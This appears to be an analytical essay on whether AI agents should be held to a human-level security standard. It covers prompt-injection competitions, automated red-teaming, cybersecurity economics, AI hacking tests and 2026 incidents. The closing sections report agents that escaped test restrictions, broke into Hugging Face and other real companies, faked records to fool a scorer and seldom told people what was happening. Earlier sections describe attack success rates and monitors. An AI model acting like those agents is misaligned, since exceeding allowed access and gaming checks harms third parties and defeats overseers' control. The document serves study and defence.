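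The program that had been through nine rounds was harder to beat than the original when it had plenty of time to compute its moves. But according to Tseng and colleagues, it is easy to tell a novice how to avoid the trap, and the versions of it that defeated the retrained programs look only subtly different to people. These programs play far better than any person in ordinary games, so a general lack of ability cannot explain these failures.

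Go is a narrow game, and programs trained by playing themselves may have gaps that language models do not. The experiments show that a very capable program can still be vulnerable to a reusable attack that needs few resources, but not how often this happens in general-purpose AI.

### What happened with AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition to attack AI agents. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They tried to make the agents break their rules, for instance by disclosing a patient's records or making a forbidden purchase. The agents' tools were simulated, so successful attacks did no real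 damage.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. At that rate, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Every model broke its rules at least once on every type of task. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or a log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. This is worrying for companies because reading other people's material is a large part of an agent's job.

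The organisers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per task, the attacks got models to break the rules on 20% to 60% of tasks, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These figures overstate what a beginner could do, because the attacks had already worked at least once, but they are a fair guide to what happens once a working attack has spread.

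The organisers also measured how well attacks on one model worked on another. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and attacks that beat the more robust models usually beat the weaker ones too. One attack, reused with only the harmful request changed, worked on 45% to 58% of tasks across three Google models and on 33% of tasks for models from two other companies. The organisers warned of correlated failures across different AI systems. They found no consistent link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

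*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, using about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind. The attacker earned a reward when it made a defending model misbehave, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their task. The attacker found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5.

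OpenAI also tested whether practice helps an attacker. On scenarios from a public contest in late 2025, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it could write only one attack. It did better when it could first try its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red, which had trained for this, did much better still. In another test, refining one attack over several attempts worked better than making the same number of independent attempts. The calculation that assumes independent attempts therefore probably understates what a persistent attacker can achieve.

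These tests were realistic in that GPT-Red could change only one piece of what the agent read, such as a single search result or a few unimportant files. But it sometimes saw everything the defending model did in response, which an outsider usually could not. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model against prompt injection so far. It concedes that "robustness remains far from solved".

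These tests showed that AI agents were easy to attack, but none of them used human employees as targets, and a determined professional might also fool a tired clerk fairly often. The case for treating AI differently depends on attackers' ability to practise in private and reuse what works, not on people being harder to fool. Both the competition and OpenAI's tests are good evidence of that ability.

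### People in unfamiliar conditions

The human-level standard uses the suitable person as a fixed benchmark, but that person's good record comes from ordinary conditions. Wei Dai, who had pressed Christiano on hostile inputs in 2016, later argued that people have the same kind of safety problems as AI. Machine learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai saw no reason to think human values were different. New technology might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement could not keep up. An AI sincerely trying to help might also produce very persuasive but wrong arguments.

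One researcher replied that people can also reason explicitly, and so should often notice when something is trying to mislead them. Explicit reasoning has served people well in conditions very different from those they evolved in. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but said both can also go wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they want to believe. He doubted that the check would protect people against much stronger manipulation than they face now.

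If Dai is right, an AI could behave exactly as a good engineer would and still be unsafe. An engineer who reviews ten changes a day, among colleagues she knows, may never approve a dangerous one. Nobody knows how she would do reviewing ten thousand a day while strangers tried every excuse they could think of on her. An AI agent may have to work in those conditions all the time.

An AI that learns from people may also inherit their weaknesses. Dai raised a version of this problem in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, which discusses Christiano's plan to protect an AI by splitting up its input so that no copy sees the whole. He asked whether such an AI could learn to be corrigible, which he took to mean roughly that it helps its users and keeps them in control. People can't access much of what they know about being helpful by introspection, and they can use it only when they see the whole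 task. An AI that learned from small fragments would miss this knowledge and take requests too literally. But if the AI showed people whole, complicated inputs to learn from their reactions, some of those inputs might corrupt the people, and the AI would then learn from their corrupted judgement.

Christiano answered by separating mistakes from attempts to escape correction. Dai had imagined asking an AI to make money and finding that it had secretly hacked into a bank, because it did not know that its user would object. Christiano regarded this as incompetence, which he thought a capable AI could probably avoid. He wanted developers to ensure that the AI would never hide its actions to prevent its user from correcting it. That is much less to learn than all of human judgement, and he thought developers had a better chance of ensuring it. This honesty would not protect a company from an agent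 that an outsider had fooled, but it would let the company find out and respond.

Dai's point counts against both the human-level standard and keeping people in charge of everything. He thought designers might be able to build AIs without these human faults and transfer some power to them. "As safe as a person" would be too low a target for those AIs.

### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

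An AI that resembles people may inherit their faults, but one that does not might be worse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives that would lead a powerful AI to disaster. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to start work at Anthropic, disputes this in an essay. He uses "human-like motives" to mean motives made of human concepts, such as honesty, rather than the motives people usually have. An AI that wanted only paperclips would count as human-like in this sense if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do.

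Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong goals could ruin the world if it pursued them with unlimited power. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to resist shutdown or otherwise go rogue. Its motives need only lead it to refuse in the situations it actually meets. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the difference appears in a situation that matters and leads to catastrophe. Two honest people would also disagree about some strange cases, and their friends can still trust both.

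Carlsmith thinks refusing forbidden actions is more like recognising pictures of cats than producing the most cat-like picture possible. An image classifier can be reliable enough for practical use even if it makes mistakes on doctored pictures that would not fool a person. Producing the most cat-like picture is a harder test of whether a system has the right concept, because searching for an extreme example can magnify a small error in the concept.

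He concedes that strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that an AI that might destroy the world has to be far more reliable than an image classifier. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, because developers can still restrict what those AIs can do. He thinks relying on strange drives in AIs smarter than people is extremely dangerous. His argument therefore fits early AI systems well, and gives some support to holding them to a modest standard.

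The argument is weaker against outside attackers. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs that go rogue on their own, so he can ask how an AI will behave on the inputs it actually receives. But an attacker can choose some of those inputs, and would look for cases in which schmonesty differs from honesty. The image classifier likewise stops being reliable once someone has a reason to doctor the pictures.

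Carlsmith also expects that if some copies of an AI went rogue on especially strange inputs, developers could use the great majority of the others to deal with the problem. This would probably work if the copies failed independently. But if the strange input was a web page that many of them had read, the copies meant to help might fail at the same time. Developers would need to know which copies could receive the same input.

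### Recalling, restricting and varying the copies

The similarity of copies also helps their developer. An attack that works on one copy in the laboratory will probably work on the copies in use, whereas an employer who tests one engineer learns little about the next. The developer can search for attacks before release, with more access than outsiders have, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. If it finds a flaw, it can update or withdraw every copy it hosts, perhaps within hours, which is much faster than an employer could retrain as many people.

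How much a recall prevents depends mostly on how soon someone notices the attack. Suppose an attack reaches 100,000 of the ten million copies each hour. If the developer notices after two hours and needs another hour to switch the agents off, 300,000 will be breached, and the recall will have prevented 97% of the possible breaches. If the attacker copies data quietly, all ten million will be breached after 100 hours, possibly before anyone notices. A recall also doesn't affect models that people have downloaded, and if hospitals and banks have come to depend on the agents, switching them all off causes harm too.

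Switching an agent off is also easier than repairing it. The Go programs' developers could block known attacks but not new ones, and ordinary software can be similar. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes an experiment with AI attackers and defenders. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, though the rounds came from continuing sessions and were not independent trials. Making a system more robust can also make it less capable. FAR.AI gives the example of an image classifier from 2022 that resisted some attacks but was only as accurate on normal pictures as unprotected classifiers had been four years earlier. Patching blocks known attacks and makes new ones harder, but copies may still share a flaw that nobody has found.

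Narrowing the agents' permissions limits the damage even from unknown flaws, and would also help if the AI itself were the adversary. Suppose a breach costs $10,000 when an agent can read a company's whole customer database, and $100 when it can read only the record it is working on. If all ten million copies fail together, narrowing their permissions cuts the damage from $100 billion to $1 billion. FAR.AI's researchers similarly favour alignment methods that still work when the AI systems involved have flaws. In 2023 they guessed there was a 20% chance of solving robustness before AI transformed the world, and a 35% chance that nobody would ever solve it.

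Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less useful, so companies will be tempted to give the access back. Permissions also limit each copy separately, so ten million agents that may each send one harmless payment request can still overwhelm a bank if they all send it at once. Someone therefore has to limit what the agents can do together. The limits must not depend on the agents' own judgement, since an attack that changes their judgement would remove them.

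Companies could also use different models. If ten developers each supplied a million of the ten million agents, and their flaws were entirely unrelated, the worst likely failure would fall from ten million breaches to one million. But it would be ten times as likely, at about one in 100,000 per year, because it could happen to any of the ten models. The average would still be ten breaches a year.

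The evidence suggests the models' flaws would be related. Attacks in the 2025 competition often worked on models from several companies, and changing the type of neural network did not protect the Go program. If an attack on one model had a 50% chance of working on each of the other nine, it would affect 5.5 million copies on average, 45% fewer than in the worst case. An attacker who needs only one way in might benefit from having ten models to try.

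Variety is probably more useful for checking work than for dividing it up. If an attack that fools the agent has the same 50% chance of fooling a different model, a reviewer built on that model would stop half of the attacks that a second copy of the agent would let through. A fixed rule or a human reviewer might stop more, because neither is likely to fail on the same inputs as the agent.

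## Ordinary computer security as a baseline

AI agents that share a flaw would join computer systems that already have many flaws. Supporters of the human-level standard include those existing flaws in their baseline. Banks, hospitals and governments get by on computers that criminals regularly break into, so to these supporters it seems odd to demand that a new kind of worker be unbreakable. But their reasoning is incomplete without an explanation of why societies have coped so far, because whatever has protected them may not last.

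### How insecure ordinary computers are

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly analysis of security incidents, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurance brokers and firms that investigate attacks. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries. In a breach, data reaches someone who has no right to it. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

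Attackers most often got in through software flaws, which they used in 31% of breaches. Stolen login details, the most common route a year earlier, fell to 13%. Many of the software flaws were already publicly known. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those attackers were already using, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, partly because the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. Suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions on their cloud accounts.

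People played a part in 62% of breaches, for example by falling for a trick. In companies' own phishing exercises, staff were much easier to fool by phone or text message than by email.

Almost half of the breaches involved ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Verizon found that 31% of victims paid, and that the median payment was about $140,000. A survey by the security company Sophos, *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), suggests a similar share. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks in the survey, and 48% of those victims paid. If nobody else paid, that is about 27% of all victims. The average recovery cost $1.7 million, so victims may spend more on recovery than on the ransom.

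These figures show that the baseline is low. Many organisations take more than a month to fix security flaws that criminals are known to be using, and most of the world's business still gets done. The figures don't give the chance that a typical company will suffer a breach in a given year, because Verizon counts the cases its contributors pass on, and nobody knows how many organisations those cases came from or how many attacks failed.

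### Why weak security has been tolerable

Like many of his colleagues, the mathematician and cryptographer Andrew Odlyzko used to complain that businesses neglected security, but he later came to think they had a point. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he observed that experts had been predicting digital disasters for decades and that none had happened, even though computers were as insecure as the experts said.

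His explanation is that computers are entangled with the physical world and its institutions. A thief who has the password to a company's bank account still has to get the money past the bank and into the hands of someone who can spend it. Large thefts need accomplices, for instance to launder the proceeds, and the more people take part, the more likely one of them is to do something stupid that investigators can trace.

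Odlyzko's best example is the fax signature. In the 1980s cryptographers worked on secure digital signatures while businesses accepted faxed signatures, which anyone could forge. This worked because a forged fax could seldom do much harm alone. The fax was one step in a deal that also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers, and a forger would have had to fake those too. Officials took a similar approach to electronic voting. Every system in use had turned out to be suspect, so they began adding a paper record to check afterwards. Paper ballots can be tampered with too, but doing so is slow.

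Odlyzko concluded that people cannot build secure systems and could not live with them if they did, because they want more flexibility than such systems allow. He suggested that engineers "build dirty", with logs that attackers cannot erase, many cross-checks between different kinds of system, and code that is deliberately hard to read. This is nearly the opposite of the security mindset, which would not rely on any of these measures. Odlyzko assumed that attackers have limited time, and pointed to widely known weaknesses that had gone unexploited for years.

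In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Odlyzko added that only well-resourced groups with plenty of time to prepare can launch a massive attack. These groups are mostly states, and he thought dealing with them was a job for armies and intelligence agencies, which can deter attacks as well as block them. Ordinary criminals want money or data and rarely try to destroy anything, so a business can concentrate on everyday precautions and backups that are hard to corrupt. He still saw a place for strict guarantees in backups, because engineers can formally verify the small systems that run them, though not a whole operating system.

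Insurance also helps, as long as firms' losses are independent. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and can cover each firm for a little over $10,000. If one flaw hits all 1,000 firms at once, the insurer owes $1 billion but has collected about $10 million.

Odlyzko went further in his 2019 essay *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important*. In a passage quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2019), he wrote that the "bean counters" had been right to give security a low priority. In the interview, he said there would surely be a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" one day, and that governments should prepare to recover from it much as they would from a solar storm. But he thought this prospect gave an ordinary company little reason to rebuild its computers.

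Some security specialists accepted much of this. Shostack, in *Cybersecurity is not very important*, thought he agreed with the essay more than he disagreed. Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, accepted that the world had coped but worried that it would stop coping once computers could act on their own and move things in the physical world, making security "a matter of life and death, and not just a matter of data".

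Readers of Schneier's blog raised two further objections. One was that the rarest events may do most of the damage, so a long quiet period is poor evidence of safety. By the rule of three, even 50 years without a digital catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance was below about 6%. The other was that the people who decide how much to spend on security are often not the people who suffer when it fails. An economic model of security spending shows how much difference this can make.

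### How much security a firm should buy

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who taught accounting at the University of Maryland, asked how much a firm should spend on security if it cares only about its own money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains their model, which starts with the probability *v* that attackers will breach some set of data under present conditions and the loss *L* that the firm would suffer. If the firm spends a further amount *z* on security, the probability falls to S(*z*, *v*). The first dollars buy the most protection, later dollars buy less, and no amount brings the probability to zero. The firm chooses *z* to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

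total expected cost = *z* + S(*z*, *v*) × *L*

A simple formula for the probability is S = *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose that *v* is 0.5, *a* is one per million dollars, and a breach would cost the firm $10 million. If it spends nothing, its expected loss is $5 million. With *z* in millions, it has to minimise

*z* + 5/(*z* + 1)

More spending is worthwhile until the next dollar removes only a dollar of expected loss, which happens when 5/(*z* + 1)² = 1, so *z* = √5 − 1, or about 1.24. The firm therefore spends about $1.24 million and accepts a 22% chance of a breach, for a total expected cost of $3.47 million. Spending another million dollars would reduce the chance to 15% but raise the total expected cost by about $300,000.

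Accepting a 22% chance of disaster is the best financial choice for the firm, though it may look negligent. Under the same formula, a firm that would lose $2 million or less should spend nothing more and accept a 50% chance. Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for two broad classes of formula, the best spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In this example the limit is $1.84 million. Others have since extended the result to many more formulas and found some for which it fails. Gordon, Loeb and a colleague still recommend the 37% limit as a general guide in work on AI-driven attacks, according to the University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026).

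If the breach also harms other people, such as patients whose medical records end up for sale, and their losses are a hundred times the firm's own, the total loss is $1.01 billion. The same calculation then gives *z* = √505 − 1, so the best amount to spend is about $21 million.

| | Best for the firm | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | $1.24 million | About $21 million |
| Chance of a breach | 22% | About 2% |
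| Expected loss to the firm | $2.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected loss to others | $224 million | $22 million |

Spending the extra $20 million would save other people about $200 million but save the firm only about $2 million, so a manager who did it voluntarily would have trouble justifying it to shareholders. The threat of lawsuits gives firms only a limited incentive to prevent damage, because a firm worth $10 million can't lose more than that, however much harm it causes.

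Although the factor of a hundred is made up, the problem it illustrates is real. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that firms may rationally underinvest in security because some of the costs fall on others. In Verizon's data, 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier, so many organisations were exposed to someone else's security decisions. Schneier's *What Will It Take?* (2021) argues that security won't improve until the economic incentives do, and that those depend on political pressure.

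This undermines part of Odlyzko's case. The accountants may have been right about their companies' money, but that does not make the resulting level of security right for society. The same goes for AI agents. A company that compares an agent with its existing computers is comparing it with a level of security that it chose while largely ignoring the harm to others. Odlyzko's observation that societies have survived this level of security still stands, and so the baseline shows what societies can bear more than what they should accept. (Whether following common practice excuses a developer is a separate question.)

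The model also assumes that attackers don't react to what the firm does, but a real attacker who meets better security in one place will look for another way in. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) calls the model one-sided because of this assumption and adds an attacker who also decides how much to invest.

### The cheapest way in

Suppose a criminal wants a company's customer records. Bribing a database administrator would cost $50,000, attacking the company's AI agent would cost $20,000, and tricking someone at the support desk would cost $5,000. The criminal will call the support desk. If the company makes its agent ten times as hard to attack, the records still cost $5,000 to steal. If it trains the support staff first, improving the agent becomes worthwhile, but only until attacking the agent costs as much as the bribe.

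This is probably the best practical argument for the human-level standard. As long as it is easier to bribe or deceive staff than to attack the AI, a company gains little by hardening the AI alone, even with a strict guarantee. An AI that is about as hard to subvert as the people around it is secure enough, and the company can spend the rest of its security budget on making its staff harder to bribe or deceive.

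Attackers often seem to get in through people. The forum essay *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* claims that most attacks by outsiders begin with gaining the means to impersonate an insider. But attackers have recently used stolen logins less and software flaws more, which suggests that the easiest route can change within a year or two. A company that neglected its agent's security because its staff were easier to fool might not notice in time that the agent had become the easier target.

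The argument also compares costs at a single company, but a criminal can reuse an attack on a popular model at other companies. An attack that costs $500,000 to develop would be the most expensive way into one company. If it works on 1,000 companies, it becomes the cheapest way in, at $500 per company, a tenth of what it costs to fool one support desk.

The argument also fails when the agent has more access than any employee, which companies may arrange on purpose. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* recommends "trust displacement", in which staff can no longer run commands on important systems and must ask an AI administrator in plain English instead. Someone who bribes an employee can then only make requests. This improves security as long as the AI can withstand malicious requests, but it makes the AI the main target.

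The easiest route also varies between attackers. Offering a bribe means revealing oneself to a person who may call the police, so an anonymous attacker abroad might prefer to send thousands of poisoned documents to the agent. If the agent itself has harmful aims, it already has access and doesn't need to find a way in, so better training for the support desk won't stop it.

The easiest-route argument is therefore sound for a company whose agent has the same access as a clerk and runs on a model that few others use, but it is much weaker for a developer whose model does sensitive work at thousands of companies.

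### Whether the baseline will hold

Odlyzko's explanation relies heavily on attackers being human. Few of them are highly skilled, their time is limited, and they make mistakes. AI could change all of this, and tests in 2026 suggest that it has begun to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete without help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.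 AISI could not tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend.

AISI also has models attack simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the model succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

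AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Designing, building and securing it took five months. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the range had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research department's Windows machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

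GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models did original security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the test mostly measured what they could do once inside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's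 Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

But the test may also understate what the models can do. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A person steering the model or a larger budget might well improve the results.

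The cost of an attack matters as much as its success rate. Small companies have had some protection because robbing them was not worth a skilled criminal's time. If a hacker could take $1,000 from a small company with a week's work but earn $3,000 elsewhere in that week, the hacker would leave the company alone. An attacker who pays $168 per attempt would profit from $1,000 targets even if only one attempt in five succeeded. The real cost would be higher than $168, since the attacker also has to get into the network, avoid detection and launder the money. Even so, much of the labour that made small companies unattractive targets would no longer be needed.

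Most criminals can't use OpenAI's best models without safeguards, but they can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to run. In 2025 these were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking, and AISI later found the gap had narrowed. Even a ten-month gap would give criminals abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's by late 2027. AISI cautions, though, that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

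By late 2025, criminals were mostly using AI to speed up familiar attacks. Verizon found that the typical attacker it studied had used or looked into AI help for 15 known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the malware written with AI help used techniques with hardly any earlier examples. These data end before the 2026 models appeared, and defences built around familiar attacks may work less well if models invent new ones.

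Some of Odlyzko's protections should still work against AI attackers. The owner of a model that breaks into a bank in 15 hours still has to find a way to spend the money, and a good backup works whether a person or a machine destroyed the original. Harm may therefore grow more slowly than the number of break-ins. Protections that depend on skilled attackers being scarce look much less secure.

If the baseline gets worse, the human-level standard becomes harder to interpret. Next year, an engineer and an AI agent may both be twice as likely to let an attacker in, only because attackers have improved. The agent would still be as safe as the engineer, but courts, insurers and recovery firms would have twice as many breaches to deal with. The argument for the standard assumes they can handle that many.

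### Whether AI will help defenders more

In the Gordon-Loeb example, AI can raise the chance of a breach before further spending (*v*), but it can also increase the protection that each dollar buys (*a*). When the firm spends the amount that is best for itself, the chance of a breach comes to

√(*v* / *aL*)

Suppose that AI attackers push *v* from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes. The firm raises its spending from $1.24 million to $2 million, but its chance of a breach still rises from 22% to 30%. If AI also makes security spending four times as effective, the firm spends $1.25 million and the chance falls to 15%, below its level before AI. In this model, the chance of a breach ends up lower than before AI if AI multiplies the effectiveness of security spending by more than it multiplies vulnerability. AI might instead multiply vulnerability by more, if old defences stop working against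 new attackers.

*Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* suggests several ways AI could improve security. It is mainly about keeping spies from stealing AI models, but the methods apply more widely. An AI could read every command an employee types, block the most suspicious ones and pass others to a colleague for review. It could write the long lists of narrow permissions that security experts recommend but hardly anyone has the patience to set up. It could also investigate every odd event on the network, while a human team has time for only a few. None of these ideas is new, but they have mostly required too much labour to carry out.

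The essay also predicts that spies inside a company will get little practice against its monitor, since their first suspicious command may get them caught. They can still practice at home on public models, which helps them if the monitor has the same weaknesses. The essay describes it as very uncertain whether its methods would radically reduce the overall risk.

Several commenters doubted that AI guards would improve security. One thought the models of the time would constantly break things even when nobody was trying to fool them. Another, who had experience managing access, pointed out that an employee who knows the company is watching one program can type the same commands into another. Staff at a company in a hurry also tend to resist narrow permissions, which require them to change how they work. The most serious objection was that the AI guard would become the best target for an attacker,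 who could subvert it to erase evidence, forge messages and get the employee who noticed the break-in fired.

A night watchman who can be bribed is a tolerable risk because he holds only a few keys and other people check on him. An AI that reads every message and controls every permission has access to everything, so judging it by the standard for a watchman, or for any single employee, would set the bar too low. The human-level standard may therefore fit worst for the most promising defensive uses of AI.

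Schneier has also set out an optimistic view in which AI gets better at finding and repairing software flaws. Developers could search their code before releasing it, and each repair would protect everyone who installed it. But organisations often take weeks to install repairs, and may never finish. Haigh wants them to deal with flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that nobody can repair or monitor, though he admits that none of this advice is new.

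Odlyzko similarly observed in his interview that known precautions would have prevented most of the damaging attacks, but companies had not bothered with them. AI may make those precautions cheap enough that more companies take them. But a criminal can start using a better model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to replace a scanner that no longer gets updates.

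## How AI agents have behaved with real access

AISI's networks were simulated, but in 2026 AI agents also broke into the systems of real companies and governments, often during AI companies' own tests and without anyone asking them to. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether agents behave as well as a suitable person would with the same access.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve secret text as proof. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these agents got around both restrictions. Some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

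OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that one of them had set up. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

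The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and obtained logins for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first public account, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' or partners' data. It rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside investigators.

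Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI and had shut the agents out by 13 July. It published its account three days later without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, when agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

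### What the agents wanted

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use could not get them into the program. They looked for a way to pass anyway. They could easily work out the correct flags by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

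OpenAI emphasizes agents looking for solutions to their tasks more. The two motives overlapped. Of the 100 agents METR examined that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, and the agents could have passed days earlier by handing in the flags they already had.

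The agents' written reasoning shows that they often knew they were exceeding their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. Others objected to smaller things. When one agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a dataset from a hacked machine, another vetoed it as manipulative.

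At least 96 of the records METR examined, about 7%, contained entries the agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small tests of a technique for fooling the scorer, and METR saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. It also found that only three to six agents considered telling a person what was going on, and none of them did.

These findings are probably more reliable on the number of agents and messages than on the agents' motives. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

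### Two months of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An agent left the first known note for other agents on 12 May. By late May a team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and took it down. The security team closed one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, which the managers in charge did not know existed. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day the agents were writing to each other again.

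OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning and flagged dangerous behaviour, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the guardrails in its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI made these estimates itself, knowing what to look for. Still, monitoring is an ordinary precaution, and it might have been enough to prevent this breach.

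OpenAI locked away the research model and, for two weeks, paused part of the training of models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It made monitoring compulsory whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests, and began rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

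### Other organisations the agents reached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into three organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the partner company that had built the tests.

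In the most serious case, which involved four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. One system belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Claude had reasoned early on that publishing the software would be wrong if this were the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. In the third case, a newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

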